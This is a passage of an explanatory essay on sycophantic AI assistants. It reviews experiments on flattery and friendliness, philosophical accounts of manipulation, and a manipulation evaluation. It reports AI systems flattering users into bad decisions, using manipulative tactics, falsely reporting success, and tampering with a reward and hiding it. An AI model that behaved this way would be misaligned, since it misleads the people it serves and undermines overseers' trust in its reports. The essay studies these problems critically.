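The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, but it brought people's choices closer together. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, although many of the changes were too small to be sure of. Only one decision, about what people would pay for coffee, showed even weak evidence of a wider gap. Conlon and Schwardmann had described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% of them predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive choices apart. The survey may have inflated this figure because it asked about sycophancy just before asking for the prediction.

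On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. But a narrower gap is not always an improvement. Two people who disagree about how much to give a stranger may both have good reasons, and if their answers converge, they may only be moving towards the chatbot's opinion. Participants also became more confident that they had chosen well, but this is weak evidence that they had, because the approving AI in the quarrel experiments had a similar effect.

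### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that slanted advice can bring people's opinions closer together because users know the chatbot flatters them and correct for it. In their model, two users with different opinions consult an AI that has useful information but tilts its answer towards what each wants to hear. Users who know the size of the tilt can subtract it and recover the information.

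Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person wants to put 70% of her savings into a stock fund and another wants to put in 30%, while the AI's information points to 50%. The AI shifts its advice by s points towards each user's preference. Both users expect a shift of e points, subtract it, and settle halfway between their own figure and the corrected advice. Their final choices are:

first user: ½ × 70 + ½ × (50 + s − e) = 60 + (s − e)/2

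second user: ½ × 30 + ½ × (50 − s + e) = 40 − (s − e)/2

The gap between them, which began at 40 points, is now 20 + (s − e).

| Actual tilt (s) | Expected tilt (e) | Gap after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 40 |

Flattery does no harm here when users fully expect it, as the second row shows the same result as honest advice. Naive users, in the third row, still move closer together, but by less. In the last row, the AI is much more sycophantic than users expect, and consulting it no longer helps, much as with the more sycophantic chatbot.

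The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as the model predicts if experience teaches users what to expect. But frequent users may just be better at getting information out of a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann tested some other explanations and found little support for them. Convergence did not depend on how long people chatted, and praise did not seem to make criticism easier to accept. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattery did, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm style did not affect people's judgement.

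Discounting praise also works only if the advice still depends on the facts. If an assistant calls every café plan bold, a user who discounts the praise is left with no information about his own plan. He might suspect that the assistant is withholding something, but he could not infer from the compliment that two cafés on the street had closed.

### How both results can hold

Both studies find that making an AI more sycophantic moves people towards the view they started with. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether a sycophantic AI leaves people worse off than no AI at all, although the studies seem to conflict on this. Suppose a man would rate himself 4.8 out of 7 for being in the right before asking anyone, 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after criticism. His ratings after the two replies differ by a full point, but approval raises his initial rating by only 0.4.

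Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one. The sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes it more likely that the critical AI Cheng and colleagues used as a comparison produced part of the effect they found. It does not directly contradict their finding, because blaming someone else is different from being unwilling to apologise.

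The studies also measured different things. Participants with a quarrel only said what they intended to do, whereas most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made choices with money at stake. A person who tells researchers that he won't apologise may still apologise the next morning.

The subject of the advice probably matters too. A chatbot has information about tax or stock funds that most people lack, and some of it reaches the user even when the advice is slanted. But its only information about the man's argument with his wife is what he has told it. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, fewer than 10% of the approving AI's replies raised the other person's point of view, so there was little in them to balance the approval.

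Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, but the moral decisions they studied were mostly about small sums and strangers. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity is involved. In the case of the café plan, the assistant could tell the man useful facts about rents and failure rates, but his identity is also involved, because the plan is his own idea and he is proud of it.

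### How much agreement do people want?

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that their participants preferred a more flattering chatbot, a preference that would push competing developers towards ever more flattery. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant.

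Ibrahim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In one of their experiments, 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with them, one was neutral and one challenged them. When asked which version they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. They said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another version to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

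The studies' different baseline chatbots may explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from the neutral version, so it was probably less agreeable than the assistants people are used to. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already about as sycophantic as commercial products. People may like the amount of agreement they now get and dislike much less or much more. They may also want more support with a personal problem than with a tax estimate.

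Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance has shown no significant upward trend since 2024. This is evidence against the idea that companies are competing to make their models ever more flattering. We would also expect this result if companies had already found the amount of flattery that users like, which may not be the amount that serves them best.

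### A month of daily conversation

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied another way of pleasing users by varying relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites the user to treat the system as a social partner. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own and takes a personal interest in the user.

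The researchers found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour. They added or subtracted the pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal (−1) to intensely friendly (+1). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

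Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people sometimes crave things they no longer enjoy. People liked the friendly versions more at first, rating them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale in the opening session. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People never rated the friendly versions as more helpful.

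Participants came to want the AI more over the same period. Their weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended rose in every group, and rose faster with the friendly versions. The friendly versions also left people 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

Averages can hide differences between users, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's ratings changed. In 45% of people, liking and wanting rose together. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a warning sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. If the friendly version is used to discuss personal matters and the cold one to discuss politics, they estimate one more for every 11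 people.

A month of friendliness from the AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or social lives. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so a large benefit or harm is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. The comparison with people who talked to the AI once is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

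*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), the published summary of a talk by a staff member at the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the trial's researchers also work, describes the results as "addiction-like patterns". That wording is stronger than the evidence. Ratings of how engaging the friendly versions were fell by only about three points over the month. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, and sadness at losing something does not by itself show dependence on it. Kirk and colleagues themselves think the main risk for most people may be displacement, in which time with the AI crowds out healthier activities.

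There is stronger evidence that the preference ratings used in training overstate how much people will like friendliness later. Developers usually collect these ratings after single conversations, when friendliness appeals most. Very intense friendliness put people off, and they became most attached to the moderately friendly version, at a strength of +0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, and that models had been getting friendlier since 2023.

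### Friends and family by comparison

A husband or a friend needs things explained and may still disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI that always agrees changes what people expect from conversations with those close to them. In one experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI, and then imagined discussing it with that person. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected that being understood would take more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

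The researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had none. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who talked to the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people who talked to the neutral AI, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. They spent as much time with other people as before, and the sycophantic AI did not make them feel less understood by them.

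Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to users comparing other people with the AI. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13, and the narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, and the drop was small, at a fifth of a point. They also reported it relative to the neutral AI group, not people who used no AI, so the neutral AI could have raised satisfaction a little.

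The two long trials found opposite trends in how well people felt the AI understood them. The feeling grew over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, which varied how much the AI agreed with people, but declined in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which varied how friendly it was. Friendliness may wear off sooner because jokes and shows of interest become familiar, while each new problem gives the AI something new to agree with. But the trials also used different models and questions, and nobody has tested this explanation.

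### Do people notice?

People can often tell that an AI is flattering them. Users complained about GPT-4o within days of the April 2025 update, and participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial rated the sycophantic AI as more validating than the others. But people can notice that an AI is supportive without noticing that it is biased. When Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote down their impressions, 7% of those with the approving AI described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% with the critical one. Some called the approving AI fair or honest even though it was following an instruction to take their side.

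*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), a study of investment advice, separated being influenced by an adviser from thinking well of it. In the study, 240 people ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned before the AI knew anything about the participant. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances, while the evidence and the recommendation stayed the same.

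With tailored arguments, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% without tailoring. Tailoring also about doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Participants said they felt more influenced, but tailoring had no detectable effect on how correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable they thought the AI was. With 240 people, the study could have missed small effects on these ratings.

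This result differs from the large political experiments, where personal information added little. People's values and finances may matter more when choosing an investment than when judging a government policy. Good financial advice should reflect the client's circumstances, but here the AI used those circumstances to make an arbitrary ranking seem suitable. Rahman and colleagues note that ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts in June 2026, which gives it the information to do either. A developer that monitored only user ratings would not see whether advice suited users or only seemed to.

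People can also mistake friendliness for personal attention. Kirk and colleagues let some versions of their model remember earlier conversations, and users noticed. But even among people whose AI had no such memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one did.

People are even worse at noticing that an assistant is wrong, as Jones and colleagues found with students who got no feedback. In another experiment, where participants did get feedback, they relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. An accurate record also increased the AI advisers' influence more than the human advisers'. Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were the best at resisting persuasion.

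Given these results, the idea that users can discount what an assistant says is only partly reassuring. Users can learn from an assistant's manner that it tends to agree with them, and allow for that. But they cannot tell from its manner which of its claims are false, and if nobody corrects them, they cannot learn how much to discount.

### What nobody has measured

All these experiments varied the AI's behaviour through instructions or by adjusting its internal activity. None tested people with models that differed only in how much their training had rewarded approval, so the effects of that training on users can only be inferred from the behaviour it tends to produce. The longest trial lasted a month, but many people have used the same assistant for years, and some tell it about most of their decisions.

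The trials mostly measured ratings, intentions and small choices. No one has tracked whether people who consult an ordinary assistant about a quarrel make up more or less often than similar people who consult nobody. No one has made such a comparison for large decisions either, such as signing a lease, where it would be hard to justify an experiment that assigned people to a flattering adviser. The trials also recruited general samples of adults, so they provide little evidence about children or people in a mental health crisis. The researchers did not ask the other people involved, such as the man's wife, who might notice a change in him before he did.

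## Can a system without clear intentions manipulate anyone?

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to leave her job and sell home-made dog food by post. Her spreadsheet leaves out the cost of delivery, which would wipe out her profit. The assistant's training rewarded praise, so it calls the plan inspiring and says she has clearly done her homework. She hands in her notice. If a colleague who wanted her to like him had noticed the missing cost and said the same thing, many people would call him manipulative. But on most accounts, manipulation requires trying to bring something about, and it is unclear whether a trained model tries to do anything.

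Conscious intention is too strict a requirement for manipulation, even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan has no such conscious aim. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do what she wants and to be reckless about how she does it. Small children can also be manipulative before they can form complicated plans. But Joan and the children do want something, such as attention or a biscuit. A theory that covers the assistant must either not require wants or identify something in the machine that serves the same function.

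### Four accounts of manipulation

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This best fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without considering whether they want one. Few real tactics work like this. Someone whose friends are pressing him to smoke, for example, still thinks about what to do. If the definition instead covers every non-rational influence, it counts graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people usually accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating, and that this is hardly ever manipulation.

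Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation similarly, as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. An example would be an advertisement timed to reach a teenager when software detects that he feels like a failure. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that internal Facebook documents described an ability to detect such feelings, though the company said it had never used it to target advertisements.

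Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden by definition, because the target usually knows that they are being guilt-tripped. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually an attempt at manipulation that someone has failed to hide, and that people can allow for an influence they know about. But sometimes the influence works anyway. Klenk mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can tempt even buyers who know why the agent did it. He also objects that, on this view, exposing manipulation is enough to end it, so the work of fighting it falls partly on the victims.

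The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in both ways, giving him a false belief about his wife and a jealousy she has done nothing to deserve. The account has trouble explaining how a teenager who nags for a new phone manipulates a parent, who may give in without any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since replied that such pressure gets people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. On his original account, the manipulator must also regard the belief or emotion as faulty, so the assistant would need its own opinion of the dog-food business.

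Klenk proposes in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator chooses a method because it works, not because it shows the other person reasons for doing, thinking or feeling something. Iago plots with great care, but he is careless in this sense because he will use whatever convinces Othello. Klenk compares this attitude with Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

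Klenk's account works best for unintended manipulation. His example is a website owner who uses software that tests several page designs and automatically keeps the most profitable one. The winning design may trick visitors into buying, even though the owner wanted only a page that sold well. Noggle's account misses this case because nobody tried to trick anyone. But Klenk's account also seems to count a job applicant as manipulative if he wears his best suit because it makes a good impression and not because it gives the employer a reason to hire him.

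### Does approval training make a system careless?

Klenk shows how his account can work without intentions. We can ask what a particular means of influence is for, rather than what the system intends. For example, a "watch next" button on a video site exists to keep people watching, whether or not the next video is worth their time.

Training on approval fits this description closely, because it rewards the answers raters prefer, whatever their reasons. The woman received praise because praise had scored well, regardless of whether it told her anything about her business.

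But good answers have the same origin. If the assistant had pointed out the missing delivery costs, it would also have done so because such answers had scored well in training. If selection by reward is enough to make an answer careless, then everything an approval-optimised system writes is manipulative, including correct advice about tax. Klenk says that an account on which generative AI is necessarily manipulative would be no help, because it would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

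One way to approach this question without settling whether the assistant has intentions is to ask why raters preferred its answers. If they preferred warnings about missing costs because they checked the figures, then the assistant gives those warnings partly because they give people reasons. The same isn't true of praise that raters preferred because it was pleasant to read. On this view, the same assistant can be careful about arithmetic, which raters can check, and careless about business plans, which they mostly can't.

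Klenk suggests a test that does not require knowing what the raters were thinking. It compares the system's answer with the one it would have given if it had aimed to show this person the relevant reasons. A difference suggests carelessness. The warning about delivery costs passes this test and the praise fails it. But someone has to decide what the better answer would have been, which is easy when the answer left out a cost and much harder when a woman asks whether to leave her husband.

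Klenk's account covers only influence that has an aim, and training had shaped the assistant's praise to win the woman's approval, not to make her resign. Strictly speaking, the assistant manipulated her into liking its answer, and her resignation was a side effect. A waiter who praises every order to get a bigger tip is in a similar position if his praise encourages a customer to eat bad fish.

### Looking for intent in behaviour

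Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a single definition. They describe four dimensions that a definition could use:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people in a certain way increases the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
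- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one definition, whether a person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

Researchers can look for incentives by diagramming the causal steps from a system's actions to its reward. In the woman's case, the answer affects how she feels about it, her feelings affect whether she clicks thumbs up, and the click produces the reward. The system therefore has an incentive to influence her feelings. If she clicks straight away, it has no such incentive to influence her resignation, because the resignation is not on the path to the reward. If the reward were her continued use of the assistant over several months, her later decisions could be on that path too. Carroll and colleagues warn that optimising over longer periods creates more opportunities for manipulation.

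A system may have an incentive that it never acts on, perhaps because it has had too little training. Carroll and colleagues include intent to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, and stress that they are not claiming the system has a mind or moral status. They describe a way to detect intent from behaviour, based on work by Kenton and colleagues. That work defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. Researchers can therefore change the effects of a behaviour and see whether the system adapts.

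Researchers could apply this to the praise by telling the assistant that the woman dislikes compliments and gives high ratings to harsh criticism. If it then invented faults in a good plan, it would seem to be pursuing her approval by whatever means worked. If it kept complimenting her, the praise would look more like a habit. But a system might also switch to criticism without planning anything, because it had learned separate habits for people who like praise and people who like criticism. Either planning or separate habits could explain why the model that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful plans only in users likely to reward it.

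Their booking assistant learned another way to earn good ratings after a filter blocked its false reports of success. This is the kind of adaptation the test is meant to detect, but it happened over rounds of training, not within a conversation. The new routes to approval came from the training process, which the developer runs.

Other definitions of intent require that the system foresaw the result, which is hard to establish because researchers cannot directly check what a language model expects to happen. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in longer conversations, addresses this by comparing the model's written thoughts with what it says to the user. It classes a model as "doubling down" if a user points out an error, the model's written thoughts include a plan not to compromise, and the model then refuses to admit any weakness. This is more direct evidence of planning than the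 reply alone, provided the written thoughts led to the reply. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, points out that models can play many roles when prompted, which makes it doubtful that an intention found in one role belongs to the model itself.

Leaving intent out of the definition also has a drawback. During training, a system may try out behaviour at random, and it could once do something covert and harmful that happened to be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think it would be too loose to call this manipulation. They also think that manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about an influence are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The claim about coercion is doubtful. A son who resents his mother's guilt trip but visits her anyway has not been coerced, because he could have stayed at home.

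### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

A different approach is to define manipulative answers instead of manipulators, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) do in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. On their definition, an AI system's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do.
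- It works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to damage people's ability to make their own decisions well.

Nothing in this definition requires the system to intend anything.

El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, which is damage to the way a person decides, from outcome harm, which results from the decision. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm and may lead to outcome harm. Honest argument involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as when good reasons persuade someone to take up a healthier diet and they develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes depend so much on circumstances. Counting calories, for example, may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight.

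If a supermarket happened to discover the woman's dog food and made her rich, she would have suffered no outcome harm, but she would still have based her decision on an assessment that ignored her figures. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) makes a similar point about Othello, who could complain of Iago's scheming even if his wife really had been unfaithful. Klenk adds that Othello would have the same complaint if Iago were a cyborg. He concludes that technology without any intentions can leave people manipulated, because being manipulated means that an injustice explains what one did. On this view, the woman was manipulated if the assistant's makers owed her an honest assessment and she did not get one.

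Some philosophers doubt that manipulation always damages people's control over their decisions. Sarah Buss argues that the target of manipulation still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as it can be early in a love affair. Her argument is a good defence of small compliments but a weaker defence of praising someone who asked for an assessment, since the woman was trying to find out whether her plan would work.

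El-Sayed and colleagues place praise and sycophancy under "trust and rapport", next to politeness, rather than under "manipulative strategies", which include threats, gaslighting and fearmongering. They do so because rapport can make people more receptive to honest arguments as well as to manipulation. This makes sense when praise comes before advice. In the woman's case, however, the praise itself served as the advice, and telling her that she had done her homework misrepresented a spreadsheet that left out a large cost.

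### One answer judged by every account

The table applies each account to the assistant that praised the dog-food plan.

| Account | Did the assistant manipulate her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | She considered the answer and took it as evidence |
| Any non-rational influence | Partly | The compliments may have moved her as much as the apparent assessment did |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, unless it had an intention | She did not know that training had rewarded praise, but nobody set out to hide it |
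| Falling short of norms (Noggle) | No, unless it made an attempt | She acquired a false belief, but nothing shows that the assistant was trying to give her one |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Yes | The praise scored well whether or not it gave her reasons |
| Behaviour explained by an injustice (Klenk) | She was manipulated, whatever the assistant is | Somebody owed her an honest assessment |
| Four dimensions (Carroll and colleagues) | No single verdict | There was an incentive, some covertness and probably harm, but intent is unproven |
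| Manipulative output (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes | The answer misrepresented her plan and made her decision worse |

Under Susser and colleagues' account and Noggle's, the assistant escapes the charge of manipulation only because it may not be capable of having intentions. Neither account implies that the woman was treated well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the compromise of saying that technology manipulates in a looser sense or has "manipulation-like" effects. This fits ordinary usage but leaves open whether anyone is to blame.

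Suppose instead that a company that sells courses for new entrepreneurs licenses the assistant and instructs it to encourage people to quit their jobs. The assistant might say exactly the same words to the woman, but the company would be deliberately trying to give her unfounded confidence while hiding its reason. It would therefore count as manipulation under both accounts, with the company as the manipulator and the assistant as its tool.

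### Is the developer the manipulator?

Nobody at the developer wanted this woman to quit her job, or even knew of her. But the encyclopedia suggests that an algorithm may count as manipulative simply because its designer took too little care to keep it from manipulating people. On this view, whether the system manipulated her depends on what the developer knew and what it did in response.

A developer that could not have foreseen the effect of its reward made a mistake but was not careless. OpenAI was more at fault in April 2025, when it released the GPT-4o update without a release test for sycophancy, even though researchers had been writing about the problem for years. That looks like carelessness in Klenk's sense, because the company relied on signs that users liked the model and did not check whether its answers gave them good reasons. A company that has measured the effect and keeps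 the reward because it brings users back is more than careless. It fits Baron's description of a manipulator who has an aim and is reckless about how she achieves it.

Knowing that something will happen is still different from intending it. A brewer knows that some customers will become alcoholics and may sincerely wish they wouldn't. A developer can likewise say that it wants satisfied users and regrets that some get bad advice. One test of this defence is whether the developer would still get what it wants if users saw through the praise. It would if they enjoy compliments they don't believe, and the false beliefs of a few are then a side effect. But if users come back because they take the praise for an honest opinion, their mistake is the means by which the developer keeps them. The defence then fails, and even on accounts that require an intention, the developer comes close to being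 a manipulator.

Developers can reasonably reply that every training method produces some bad answers, and that a company has taken care if it measures sycophancy, reduces it and warns users, even if a user still receives undeserved praise. The work is also divided among many people. A rater chooses the more pleasant answer, an engineer combines several rewards that each look beneficial, and a manager approves the release. Perhaps none of them has done anything manipulative. This is a good argument for not accusing the engineer, but a weak defence of the company, because only the company can see how their decisions combine.

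The company can also be at fault without being a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when the systems behave unpredictably. A builder whose scaffolding collapses is responsible for the injuries although he attacked no one. Some philosophers think the dispute over definitions matters less than it seems. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Anne Barnhill argues that it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that troubles people and ask whether it is a problem. In the woman's case, that feature is that she would have received the same assessment if her figures had been good.

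### Turning the concept into a measurement

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure manipulation without first deciding what a model intends. They measure process harm and outcome harm separately. The first, which they call propensity, is how often the model uses manipulative tactics. The second, which they call efficacy, is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

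The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three subjects (public policy, investment and health). Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards, both of which favoured one side. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. In the other, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment to support a cause or try a food supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

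To measure propensity, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers had asked for them, and in 8.8% when the model had only the hidden goal. The table shows how much the extra tactics helped.

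| Subject | Model compared with cards | Effect of asking for manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more opinions and won more support for petitions | No significant difference |
| Investment | Both versions changed more opinions and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more existing opinions, but did not significantly affect reversals or investing |
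| Health | The version with only a goal strengthened fewer opinions | Reversed more opinions |

More than tripling the rate of manipulative tactics made no detectable difference to the results on policy. Some tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may, for example, have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

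Separating the two quantities was a good decision, because a developer that measured only changes of opinion could not tell a manipulative model from a well-informed one. But neither number measures manipulation exactly. Efficacy includes people whom the model convinced with sound arguments. Propensity depends on recognising manipulation from the words alone, which Klenk doubts anyone can do reliably. His example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. An appeal to fear may likewise be an accurate warning.

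The studies also differ from the case of the woman with the dog-food business. As in most persuasion experiments, the model had a side to argue. Akbulut and colleagues took their eight tactics from El-Sayed and colleagues' list, but did not include praise, flattery or sycophancy. If the model had called her plan inspiring and told her she had done her homework, they would have counted the reply as free of manipulation.

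## What is wrong with winning trust by pleasing people?

An assistant can please someone without threats, guilt trips or lies. Suppose a retired nurse has written a 300-page novel and asks an assistant whether it is ready to send to literary agents. The assistant replies that the opening is gripping, the dialogue sounds natural and her years on hospital wards show on every page. All of this is true, and she enjoys the conversation. But the assistant doesn't mention that the plot stalls for ninety pages in the middle. She sends the book to every agent on her list, and agents rarely reconsider a novel they have rejected.

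The obvious complaint is that the assistant's reply misled the nurse, because a list of strengths sounds like a yes. Du and colleagues note that flattery often consists of accurate statements that add up to a biased assessment, since the flatterer dwells on strengths and omits faults. To see whether anything else is wrong with the reply, suppose that the middle of the book is fine and the novel really is ready. The nurse now deserves all the praise, but the assistant would have praised the weaker version in the same way. If its reply is still wrong, the reason can't be that it gave her a false belief.

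### The obsequious person and the flatterer

Book 4 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* describes people who praise everything, never object and think it their duty to "give no pain to the people they meet". Aristotle calls them obsequious if they want only to be pleasant, and flatterers if they want money or what it buys. Quarrelsome people, at the other extreme, oppose everything and don't care whom they hurt. The good character between these extremes has no name, though Aristotle says it resembles friendship without the affection. Someone with this character prefers to give pleasure, but will cause a small pain for the sake of a greater good later. He behaves this way towards strangers as well as friends, adjusting to what suits each.

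On Aristotle's account, then, pleasing people is wrong only when a little pain would serve them better. The nurse, for example, would have been better off hearing about the ninety slow pages, even if it hurt a little.

The philosophers Turner and Eisikovits apply Aristotle's two roles to AI. *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), a summary of their paper, reports that they call sycophancy an "artificial vice" and describe the AI system as obsequious and the companies that profit from it as flatterers. *When the market asks no price*, an article on chatbots, adds that they identify three commercial pressures towards sycophancy: engagement metrics, data collection and the wish to avoid liability.

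This division fits Aristotle's definitions well. The assistant gains nothing from the nurse's good mood, while its maker may gain a subscriber. But every shop with polite staff pleases people for money, so that motive alone doesn't make a company a flatterer in a bad sense. A company deserves the charge if it knows its assistant tells people what they want to hear and leaves it that way because they come back, but not if it accepts lower ratings to correct the fault.

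It is less clear that the machine can have a vice, because Aristotle's good companion acts as he does out of being a certain kind of person, and an assistant may not be a person at all. Humphreys (2025), in *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, looks instead at training, and asks whether combining many people's preferences can give a model a collective epistemic vice, meaning a trait that damages knowledge, without making the model an agent. Each rater may have only a slight, forgivable liking for pleasant answers, but training can turn those likings into a firm habit in the model that none of the raters has.

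Aristotle also offers a simpler answer. He says elsewhere that the excellence of an eye or a horse is whatever makes it do its work well. In this sense, an adviser that never delivers bad news is bad in the way a blunt knife is bad. This judgement requires only that the adviser have a stable tendency, though it may have more than one. As Ye and colleagues point out, researchers have applied "sycophancy" to behaviours as different as agreeing with a false claim and withholding criticism, so a model may have one of these habits without the others.

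There is also a little evidence that these habits can lead to worse ones. *Governing AI through character*, an article on Anthropic's public texts, describes an experiment in which a model was trained on a series of tasks that began with political sycophancy and progressed to more serious ways of gaming a reward. The model then tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide it in seven of those, while a model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. However, the tampering was rare, at about 0.14% of trials, and the training included worse behaviour than flattery.

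Under the argument from character, the blame falls on whoever made the assistant or keeps it in use, since people don't blame a tool for its defects. The argument does explain what is wrong when the novel is good, because character concerns what someone would have done in other circumstances, and this assistant would have praised a bad novel too.

### Praise that carries no information

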